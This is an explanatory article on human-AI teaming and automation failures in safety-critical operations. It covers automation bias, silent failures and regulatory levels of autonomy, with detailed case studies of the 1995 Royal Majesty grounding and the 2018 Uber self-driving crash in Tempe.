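# Human-AI teaming in safety-critical operations: how AI shapes what operators see and decide, and why it can fail without warning

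## What human-AI teaming is and how it differs from decision support

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system share a task, depend on each other's work and adjust to each other as they do it. Such teams now exist in hospitals, vehicles, air traffic management and military operations. The operator is the person who works with the system in real time and is responsible for the outcome, such as a nurse, driver, air traffic controller or intelligence analyst.

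Many drivers already know a simple form of human-AI teaming from using driver assistance on a motorway. Cameras and radar detect the traffic, software estimates where each vehicle is heading, and the car steers and brakes to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The system does most of the driving, while the driver supervises it and takes the wheel if something goes wrong. A navigation app that suggests the next exit is decision support, because the person still does all of the driving.

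### Tool or teammate

The navigation app is an example of decision support, also known as an advisory tool, which offers information or a recommendation and leaves the choice and the action to a person. The line between such a tool and a team is less clear. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is a review of the research by a US National Academies committee of eleven specialists for the US Air Force. It uses an existing definition of a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task.

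Interdependence is the most important part of that definition. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the committee does not count them as teammates, because they do not depend on the soldier in return and there is no shared understanding between them. Several people who each report separately to an officer and wait for orders are not a team either. An AI system qualifies as a teammate if its work and the operator's work depend on each other and it can do some of its part without waiting for instructions. The committee adds that a team's performance cannot be broken down into the separate performances of its members, so testing the AI system alone does not show how well it and the operator will perform together.

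The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because he thinks designers who use it raise expectations that the product may not meet, leaving users misled and disappointed. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control. The committee replied that a team member need not be human, since military units have long worked with birds and other animals, and that calling a machine a teammate does not make it a person's equal in responsibility or authority. It also considered the word useful because it directs designers towards mutual support and back-up.

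That reply addresses the question of who can belong to a team better than it addresses the worry about users. Shneiderman was warning about labels that overstate what a product can do, and the committee itself conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell substantially short of what an effective teammate needs. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but it is still unclear whether users understand where they fall short. The two sides hardly differ on authority, because both want the human in charge. Even so, the training specialists of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society point out in *TG of the Month* that the choice of word shapes how instructors prepare people to work with AI.

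### Four stages at which a machine can take over

Engineers needed a way to describe the many arrangements between pure advice and full control. Later researchers keep returning to the model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides work into four stages that mirror the steps by which people process information. A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot, independently of the others.

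- Information acquisition means sensing and registering data. In the car, cameras and radar do this.
- Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. Software identifies a shape as a lorry and estimates that it will drift into the lane.
- Decision-making means selecting one option among several, here braking over steering around.
- Action implementation means carrying the choice out. The car applies the brakes.

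Decision support can assist in the first three stages, but it doesn't make the final choice. The assistance system in the car operates in all four. A machine may also do all the sensing but leave the choice to a person, or carry out what a person has chosen.

The benefits and risks of AI depend on which stage of a task it takes over. From several decades of experiments, the National Academies committee concluded that AI which helps people understand events, particularly by combining large and varied data, does the most good and is least likely to leave them unable to step in. AI that performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, leaves people least prepared to step in. More automation gives better results while everything works and worse problems when it fails, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

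Critics complain that scales of this kind treat people and machines as interchangeable parts and fix the division of labour in advance. Defenders, including the human factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley, answer that the division can shift from moment to moment and that designers have to choose one anyway. The critics have a point about how people use the scales, but their complaint applies less to the four-stage model itself, because Parasuraman and colleagues warned at the outset that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it.

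### EASA's scale, from assistance to advanced automation

Regulators need a coarser label that they can attach to a product. In its machine learning guidance (second issue, March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) built a scale on the four stages. The scale ranks systems by authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the end user | Example |
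|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full | Sorting incoming information by some criterion |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the choice between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
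| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, advanced automation with a safeguard | Decides and acts, with a person ready to override | Limited, when an alert sounds | A fleet of drones whose supervisor can end one drone's flight |

The last level, 3B, covers systems that operate with no end user. EASA reserves "human-AI teaming" for Level 2, which it splits into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps a person reach their own goal, and tasks are divided in a pattern set by the designers. In collaboration, the person and the system pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system manages speed while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. Collaboration therefore depends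 on communication, which is why EASA imagines a virtual co-pilot that converses in ordinary language.

A system keeps the level of its highest capability even during hours when it does much less, and an applicant in doubt has to assume the higher level. Level 3 remains the least settled part of the classification. EASA (2026) published proposed guidance on it in June and took comments until August. The detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation that EASA proposed in November 2025 are also not yet final.

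### What supervision asks of a person

An operator has to know what is going on to step in at the right moment. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness. The National Academies committee uses Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future. A driver who sees brake lights, understands that the traffic is stopping and expects the lorry behind to need more room has all three.

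An AI system can support or degrade each level of situation awareness. Sensor data may be missing or contradictory, an algorithm may misclassify good data, and a forecast may fail even when everything before it was right. The National Academies committee treats the operator's grasp of these uncertainties as part of situation awareness, but an operator who sees only a finished answer has little basis for judging them. People who monitor automation are also slower to notice a problem, and then to understand it, than people who do the work by hand. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of what they need to know when they have to take over.

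Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when a doctor reads "no fracture" on a screen and stops examining the X-ray. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, as when a driver answers messages while an imperfect system steers. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, noted that researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and tried to explain both through attention. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Such competition is common because people usually install automation so that they can do something else.

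Both tendencies undermine the common safety assumption that a person who reviews a machine's output provides an independent check. Suppose an AI system misses one target in ten, and so does an analyst working alone. If the two search independently and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will miss only one target in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the analyst looks only where the system points, the pair will still miss one in ten, because the analyst won't find any target the system missed. This is called correlated error: team members go wrong on the same case because one misled the other or because both relied on the same faulty source.

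In experiments, people have behaved more like the analyst who follows the pointer. They tend to anchor on a recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, according to research the National Academies committee collected. When the system was wrong, its users were 30 to 60 percent more likely to err than people who had received no advice. In another study, air traffic controllers did better alone than with an imperfect tool for detecting conflicts between aircraft. These experiments date from 1994 to 2005 and tested older kinds of automation, so the figures should not be applied to present systems. But the experiments suggest that the problem lies in how people respond to recommendations, which a better machine would not obviously change.

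Operators should aim for calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. A driver does this by letting the car steer on a clearly marked motorway and taking the wheel at roadworks where the markings contradict each other. Distrust can be as poorly calibrated as trust. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists both among the hazards of AI and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

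### How influence can exceed that of a recommendation

EASA's levels rank systems by formal authority, but a system with very little authority can still have a great deal of influence. Under EASA's rules, a system that shows a pilot only some of the possible courses of action still belongs to Level 1B, and the pilot still has "full" authority. That authority means less when the system has shortened the list of options. To judge how much a system shaped an outcome, we need to consider how it could have done so. There are at least six ways, and we need evidence to tell whether any of them operated in a particular accident or experiment.

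A system can determine what the operator sees by filtering or ranking information before it recommends anything. Operators cannot weigh a fact that never reaches the screen. In experiments where automation highlighted targets in a visual scene, people were more likely to pick a highlighted target even when it was wrong, and more likely to miss targets that were not highlighted.

The way a system presents options can affect what an operator chooses. In a study described by the National Academies committee, Friesen and colleagues (2021) gave helicopter pilots two kinds of route-planning display. The pilots were free to choose their route with either one. When the display generated one specific path, they tended to follow it even though better paths would have saved fuel and time. They were more likely to find the best route when the display showed the constraints and several possible paths.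 Other studies suggest that it also matters whether the person or the machine proposes first.

When an AI system sets the pace, an operator may have the right to refuse but no time to do so. A NATO working group included time to engage with a system and alter its behaviour among the conditions of meaningful human control, alongside freedom of choice, sufficient understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do. Advice can also slow people down. In one study, decisions took markedly longer when the system reported similar confidence in several options.

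Some systems act without waiting for the operator to decide. This can be the right design, but it still shifts influence from the person to the machine. For example, the US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with an automatic system that takes over the controls when a collision with the ground is imminent. It does not recommend an action first because the pilot would have only seconds to consider it. The National Academies committee reports that the system has been credited with saving several lives, but that it may also make pilots more complacent.

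Some AI systems write records that other people rely on, such as summaries, log entries and database labels. These records can remain in use long after they are written. A colleague on the next shift may mistake one for a person's observation, and two analysts may agree only because they read the same entry. This influence is hard to trace because the people affected may never have used the system.

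Operators' manual skills can fade when a machine does the work, and the National Academies committee adds that newcomers who only supervise may never acquire them. Such operators still have the authority to overrule the system but lack the skills to judge when they should. A test that compares performance with and without the AI on a single afternoon would not detect this effect.

Most of these questions are best answered by comparing what the same people, or similar ones, do when the display or the order of events changes, or when there is no system at all. Experiments can make this comparison. An accident happens only once, so an investigator who finds that an operator followed a machine still has to ask what the operator would have done without it.

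### Announced, intermittent and silent failures

Calibrated reliance requires some sign of when the machine is wrong, and some failures give clearer signs than others. In an announced failure, the system reports that something has gone wrong. For example, a car might sound a chime, turn its display red and hand the steering back to the driver. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made such reports a minimum requirement in its 2003 design standard for automation, which calls for systems to inform the user of their operating mode and of any failure or degradation. An announced failure can still end badly if the warning comes too late or the operator has lost track of the situation, but the operator at least knows there is a problem.

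An intermittent or inconsistent failure gives a weaker sign. The output comes and goes or contradicts itself, as when a lane-keeping system loses the road markings on some bends and finds them on others. A watchful operator can learn from this, but a busy one may dismiss it as a passing glitch, especially after it has corrected itself a few times. The inconsistency may also stay inside the software, where no operator could see it.

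A silent failure is an error that produces normal-looking output and triggers no alarm. For example, a hospital tool might mistake last week's blood test for today's and display a low risk score in the usual place and colour. The score looks the same as a correct one, so the operator lacks the usual cue to check it.

Systems that learn from data are prone to failures of this kind. A trained model will generally return an answer for any input it can process, even input unlike its training data, and it may apply old patterns where they do not fit. The National Academies committee observed that the logic of such software often cannot be inspected, so biases may go undetected. Users typically cannot judge how far to rely on a given recommendation.

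Some models can estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs, and EASA suggests that these estimates could feed a monitor. This would give warning of some failures that would otherwise be silent, but it would miss cases where the model is confidently wrong or receives false data from a sensor that appears to be working. The National Academies committee notes that making the system more transparent helps only once the operator's attention is on it. The dependable check against a silent failure is information that does not pass through the same system, such as a second instrument or a look out of the window, but someone needs a reason to consult it.

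## The grounding of the Royal Majesty: a navigation system that failed silently for 34 hours

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a sandbank near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on the night of 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship's navigation equipment was conventional automation, which followed rules that engineers had written in advance and learned nothing from data. There was no AI on board, but the case is useful because investigators could trace a silent failure from a loose cable to the officers' decisions.

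The main source is the official report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). It draws on equipment logs, bench tests and sworn testimony. Because the ship grounded in international waters, the Board could not summon witnesses or records itself and had to work through a Coast Guard inquiry.

### A loose cable and a slow drift

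The ship left St George's, Bermuda, at about noon on 9 June on a 677-nautical-mile voyage to Boston. Its GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and passed it to an autopilot, which steered along a programmed track. A separate receiver used Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the positions from the two receivers and found them within a mile of each other.

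At 12:52 the satellite signal dropped out. It came back at 13:09 and disappeared for good less than three minutes later. The antenna cable had pulled out of its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members walked and painted, but the NTSB could not establish what had dislodged it.

The cruise line had set the receiver to switch to dead reckoning whenever it lost the satellite signal. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known point, speed and compass heading, and does not account for wind or current. The wind blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots, and the ship drifted west-southwest by roughly half a mile an hour. The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions, so it did not correct for the drift.

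When the ship grounded at 22:25 the next day, it was about 17 miles west of its track. The NTSB wrote that the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours, although by the times in its report, the ship grounded about 33 and a half hours after the first signal loss.

### Why no alarm reached the crew

The receiver detected the loss of the satellites and signalled it in four ways. None of them got through.

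- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, in a chart room behind the officers' console.
- It displayed the letters SOL and DR, for "solution" and "dead reckoning", on a small screen in the same room. The letters were much smaller than the position figures, which looked the same as ever.
- It changed a marker in its data from "valid" to "invalid". The autopilot's software did not read the marker.
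- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm. The installer had not connected one.

The autopilot did not read the marker because the two manufacturers had different expectations of how the receiver would signal a failure. Raytheon, which made the receiver, labelled its data as GPS in both modes because the industry's data standard had no mode label for dead reckoning. Raytheon relied on the marker to show that something was wrong. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a device with a GPS label would send only satellite positions, and that a failed one would send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. The NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the marker.

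The autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from its own by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, the receiver also used dead reckoning, with the same gyrocompass and speed log as the autopilot. Those instruments did not account for the ship's drift, so both positions had almost the same growing error. The alarm compared only these two positions, and the difference between them stayed near zero however far the ship drifted.

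Another alarm was supposed to sound if the ship left its track. But it measured the distance between the track and the ship's reported position, and the autopilot was steering to keep that distance small.

The officers had some reason to expect a warning. They were used to short GPS dropouts, which they called "chopping". During these, the position jumped, the map lurched around the radar screen and the 200-metre alarm usually sounded. The officers learned from these dropouts that bad GPS data was easy to notice. The NTSB suspected that they had come to rely on the alarm, which was only a backup, and had stopped looking for the letters on the receiver. It called this "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry.

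### Displays that shared a source

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required. The captain visited the bridge several times and compared the chart with the map on the radar screen. The two always agreed, but the officers had taken the chart coordinates from the GPS receiver, which also supplied the map. The agreement showed only that they had copied the numbers correctly. This is false confirmation, in which displays that share a source agree whether or not the source is right.

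The ship had equipment that could have exposed the error. The Loran-C receiver showed the correct position at the grounding site. At its usual setting of three metres, the depth alarm would have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the harbour setting. The one radar in use was set to a range of six miles, but at twelve it would have shown Nantucket.

The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because a ship drifting at a steady rate would have been about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

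### How the map shaped what the officers saw

A line of buoys marks the shipping lanes into Boston. The officers expected to pass the BA buoy at the entrance and then the BB buoy. On the evening of 10 June, they had several chances to discover that the ship was off course.

| Time | What appeared | Likely explanation | Response of the officer on watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target where the map showed BA | The AR buoy, 15 miles from BA | Took it for BA without seeing it |
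| About 20:30 | A yellow light to port | Not established | Acknowledged the lookout's report and did nothing |
| Soon afterwards | High red lights to port | Radio towers on Nantucket | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| By 21:45 | No BB buoy | The ship was miles to the west | Told the master he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | Probably waves breaking over shoals | Acknowledged the report and did nothing |

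The mistake over the first buoy is the easiest to understand. By coincidence, another buoy appeared on radar at about the time, bearing and distance at which the chief officer expected BA. Because the ship's displayed position was wrong, the ambiguous echo lay on top of the BA symbol on his screen and seemed to confirm that the ship was on course. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy directly, and he later explained that the GPS and the map had made visual confirmation seem unnecessary.

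The second officer, who took over at 20:00, told the master he had seen the BB buoy when he had not. He testified that he had reported it because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick it up. His reasoning shows how much weight he gave the display, but it does not excuse the false report, which also removed the master's best chance of finding the error.

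Even a correct warning could look irrelevant. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave a position close to where the *Royal Majesty* actually was. The NTSB could not determine whether the second officer heard the call. It considered it reasonable that he did not reply, partly because the position was about 17 miles from where he thought the ship was.

At about 22:20 the ship swung to port and then sharply to starboard. The second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the other radar, saw Nantucket less than ten miles away and ordered a hard right turn. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The NTSB wrote that the officers had been "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

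### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Twelve years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had explained why people make poor supervisors of machines. She began with designers who consider operators unreliable and automate as much as possible. This leaves operators mainly to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice, and people lose skills they do not use. Operators usually have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation, and by then their skills have declined. Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.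 Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She concluded that operators may matter more as automation advances, and that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

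The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* match her point about logs almost exactly, because the officers copied coordinates from a screen without taking in the warning letters on it. Her point about training also fits, since the second officer had learned the system during three weeks on the job, probably with little experience of malfunctions, and the cruise line had not bought the classroom or simulator courses that STN Atlas offered.

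Lost skill is a weaker explanation, because all the officers had worked on ships without integrated bridge systems and the checks they skipped were elementary, such as looking up a flashing light on a chart. They probably still knew how to do these checks but saw no need to. The NTSB suggested that about three and a half years of reliable GPS had persuaded them that a second source was unnecessary.

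*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the human factors profession, which relies mainly on training, procedures, design and automation, tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its common solutions would work without that variation. The grounding supports this criticism, since the officers followed the master's plotting rule faithfully and the ship still ran aground. Better design would have helped, though. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and an alarm that kept sounding until someone switched it off would have alerted the crew soon after they left Bermuda.

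### Automation surprises

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on flight simulations, surveys and incident reports to study how airline crews lose track of what their equipment is doing. An automation surprise occurs when the equipment does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

A mismatch between what the crew believes the equipment is doing and what it is actually doing often begins with a change of mode, which may follow from a mistaken input or happen automatically. If the displays give weak feedback, the mismatch can last until the aircraft behaves oddly, for example by flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then the crew may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't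 fully understand it, and feedback is weak.

All of these conditions were present on the *Royal Majesty*. The receiver changed mode automatically. The officers knew what SOL and DR meant, but they probably did not realise that the 200-metre alarm could miss such a failure. The feedback was a chirp and a few small letters. The officers noticed a problem only when the ship swerved, five minutes before it grounded.

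Woods and Sarter also distinguish available data, which only has to appear somewhere, from observability, which depends on how much mental work people need to do to extract the data's meaning. A recorder on the rear wall of the bridge spent almost the whole voyage printing courses of 197° and 000° while the ship steered about 336°. Investigators later used the printout to date the navigation failure, but it had not helped the officers notice that failure.

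Some defenders of cockpit automation blamed such cases on crews who misused sound equipment, while other people blamed too much automation. Woods and Sarter rejected both explanations and blamed poor coordination between people and machines. They also warned that missed clues look obvious in hindsight. The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, their inadequate training, the system's design and the second officer's failure to act. The warning about hindsight is persuasive for the letters in the chart room, but much less so for the invented buoy sighting.

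Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes a related split between researchers who study individual thinking and those who study how people and equipment make sense of a situation together. The change of watch at 20:00 supports the second approach. The chief officer didn't tell the second officer or the master that he had not seen the BA buoy with his own eyes, so they had no reason to question it.

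### False positions on ships today

Ships now depend much more heavily on satellites, and deliberate interference has become another source of false positions. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, while spoofing imitates them so the receiver calculates the wrong position. A report by Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, which drew on a survey of 300 captains, estimated that interference affects hundreds of vessels every day, according to GPS World. In an open letter that the Estonian Ministry of Climate (2026) released in January, coastal states blamed Russia for growing interference in the Baltic.

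Spoofing may have caused the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) described tracking data that jumped about and at one point placed the ship some 80 kilometres inland. Schuler's *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025) reported that an analyst at the tracking company Pole Star Global had concluded that fake signals gave the crew inaccurate positions. The shipping association BIMCO is more cautious, writing that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. These conclusions come from tracking data, not an official accident investigation. The data make false positions likely but do not show what the officers saw on the bridge or whether they noticed the jumps.

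A closer parallel to the *Royal Majesty* occurred in May 2022, when one of three GPS units on the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* began sending out wrong positions in the Great Barrier Reef, probably because of an antenna fault. According to gCaptain's report on the official Australian investigation, the same error appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the system that broadcasts the ship's position to others. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef while a pilot was on board.

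Two Swedish investigations found that crews relied too heavily on what their screens showed. The ferry *Marco Polo* lost its GPS signal in October 2023, ran aground twice in eleven minutes and spilled heavy fuel oil. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the crew had relied on a single method of navigation. The bulk carrier *Meshka* grounded between Sweden and Denmark in May 2025 because its electronic chart lacked detailed coverage of the area. The authority's *MESHKA* (2026) found that the crew did not notice that several navigation marks they passed were missing from the chart, and that they acknowledged a depth alarm without acting on it.

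### What carries over to AI

Much of what went wrong on the Royal Majesty could also happen with a system that learns from data. A wrong answer from a trained model can look just like a right one, and people can stop checking after a long run of good answers. Two screens that draw on the same stale targeting data will match, just as the chart and the radar map did. A model may also produce a useful estimate of its own uncertainty that never reaches the operator because the next piece of software ignores it.

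Unlike many learned systems, the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver detected its own failure within seconds, and engineers only had to connect its warning properly. A trained model can be confidently wrong while every part of it works as designed, so it may not produce a warning.

The fault on the ship was also easy to reproduce. When investigators broke the antenna connection in a bench test, the receiver switched to dead reckoning within two or three seconds. The NTSB concluded that a systematic review of how each component could fail would probably have exposed the weakness before the accident. Such a review is much harder for a learned system, whose errors depend on its inputs and can occur when no component is broken.

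The ship's position error grew steadily, so one independent fix late in the voyage would have exposed it. But a learned system can classify one object correctly and misclassify the next, so a successful check gives less assurance about its later classifications.

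## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: changing classifications and a driver who was not told

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over in an emergency. Unlike the receiver on the *Royal Majesty*, which produced the same kind of error for more than a day, the car's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg within five seconds. It did not report any of these changes to Vasquez.

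NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video and Vasquez's phone records. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car drove itself around a mapped loop of about 11 miles, handling the turns and traffic lights. Uber's cars had driven this route some 50,000 times, and Vasquez had supervised the drive 73 times.

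### The last six seconds

To avoid a moving object, the software had to predict where the object would go. It first classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then assigned the object a likely goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. Finally, it predicted a path from the goal and the object's earlier positions.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could not tell from a single position which way the object was moving, so it had to start its prediction again. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

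Herzberg was about 107 metres ahead when the radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
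| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

Each time the classification changed, the software lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane. When it kept a classification long enough to predict her movement, the prediction was wrong because it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling with the traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

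The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber prepared its human operators for jaywalkers by using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

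After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself and changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much discarding the earlier positions contributed to the crash.

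### The one-second delay before braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. The software gave no alert when the pause began.

After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would reduce the force of the impact. The alert therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked after the crash.

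Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, under that limit, braking from the moment the software detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives a little over 20 mph. The software had lost far more time earlier, when it tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting her path.

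The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which favours its product, but in track tests by a British research organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems after the crash.

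### Why the changes stayed invisible

A person who could not tell whether the shape ahead was a car, a bicycle or something else would probably slow down. The repeated switching between classifications could have served as a similar sign of doubt, but Uber's software planned its route using only the latest classification, which it treated as settled. The switching also differed from a language model's tendency to answer the same question differently each time, because here the sensor data changed from moment to moment.

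The car did not show Vasquez that its classification of Herzberg kept changing. A tablet on the dashboard displayed the route and the car's movement but gave no alert in the moments before the crash. The software recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car continued in its lane at about 44 mph, then slowed slightly for a planned right turn at the next junction. An operator who noticed the slowing could have mistaken it for a response to Herzberg.

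About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the car announced that the self-driving system was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. The alert before the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to respond. Announcements like the earlier one may have encouraged her to expect a warning whenever the car needed her, much as the officers on the *Royal Majesty* expected bad GPS data to set off an alarm.

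Displaying every change of classification would not have solved the problem, because the software tracked many objects at once and an operator can't watch a stream of labels and the road at the same time. A more useful design might slow the car or sound a tone when an object near the car's lane kept changing class. This would cause more false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid, but a false alarm does much less harm if the car only slows gently.

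### The driver's inattention and Uber's decisions

Vasquez spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it.

Her account was streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records contradict this. Her lawyers later claimed that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind wheel fatal self driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023). If so, she may have been distracted by work, but she was still not watching the road.

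An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached Herzberg. Streetlights lit her path and nothing blocked the view. Four days later, in the same lighting, a police officer driving the car towards the site could see a similarly dressed colleague from about 194 metres. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so the test probably overstates how early a driver would have noticed Herzberg.

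Uber had made inattention more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, explaining that the new tablet made note-taking simpler and that single operators allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and their presence might have discouraged Vasquez from using her phone.

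Uber could also have discovered the problem, because a camera recorded each operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Managers usually checked recordings after a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones; they retrained nine and dismissed nine. These cases should have suggested to Uber that the problem went beyond a few individuals.

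The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. It also noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and added a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds.

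### The moral crumple zone

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

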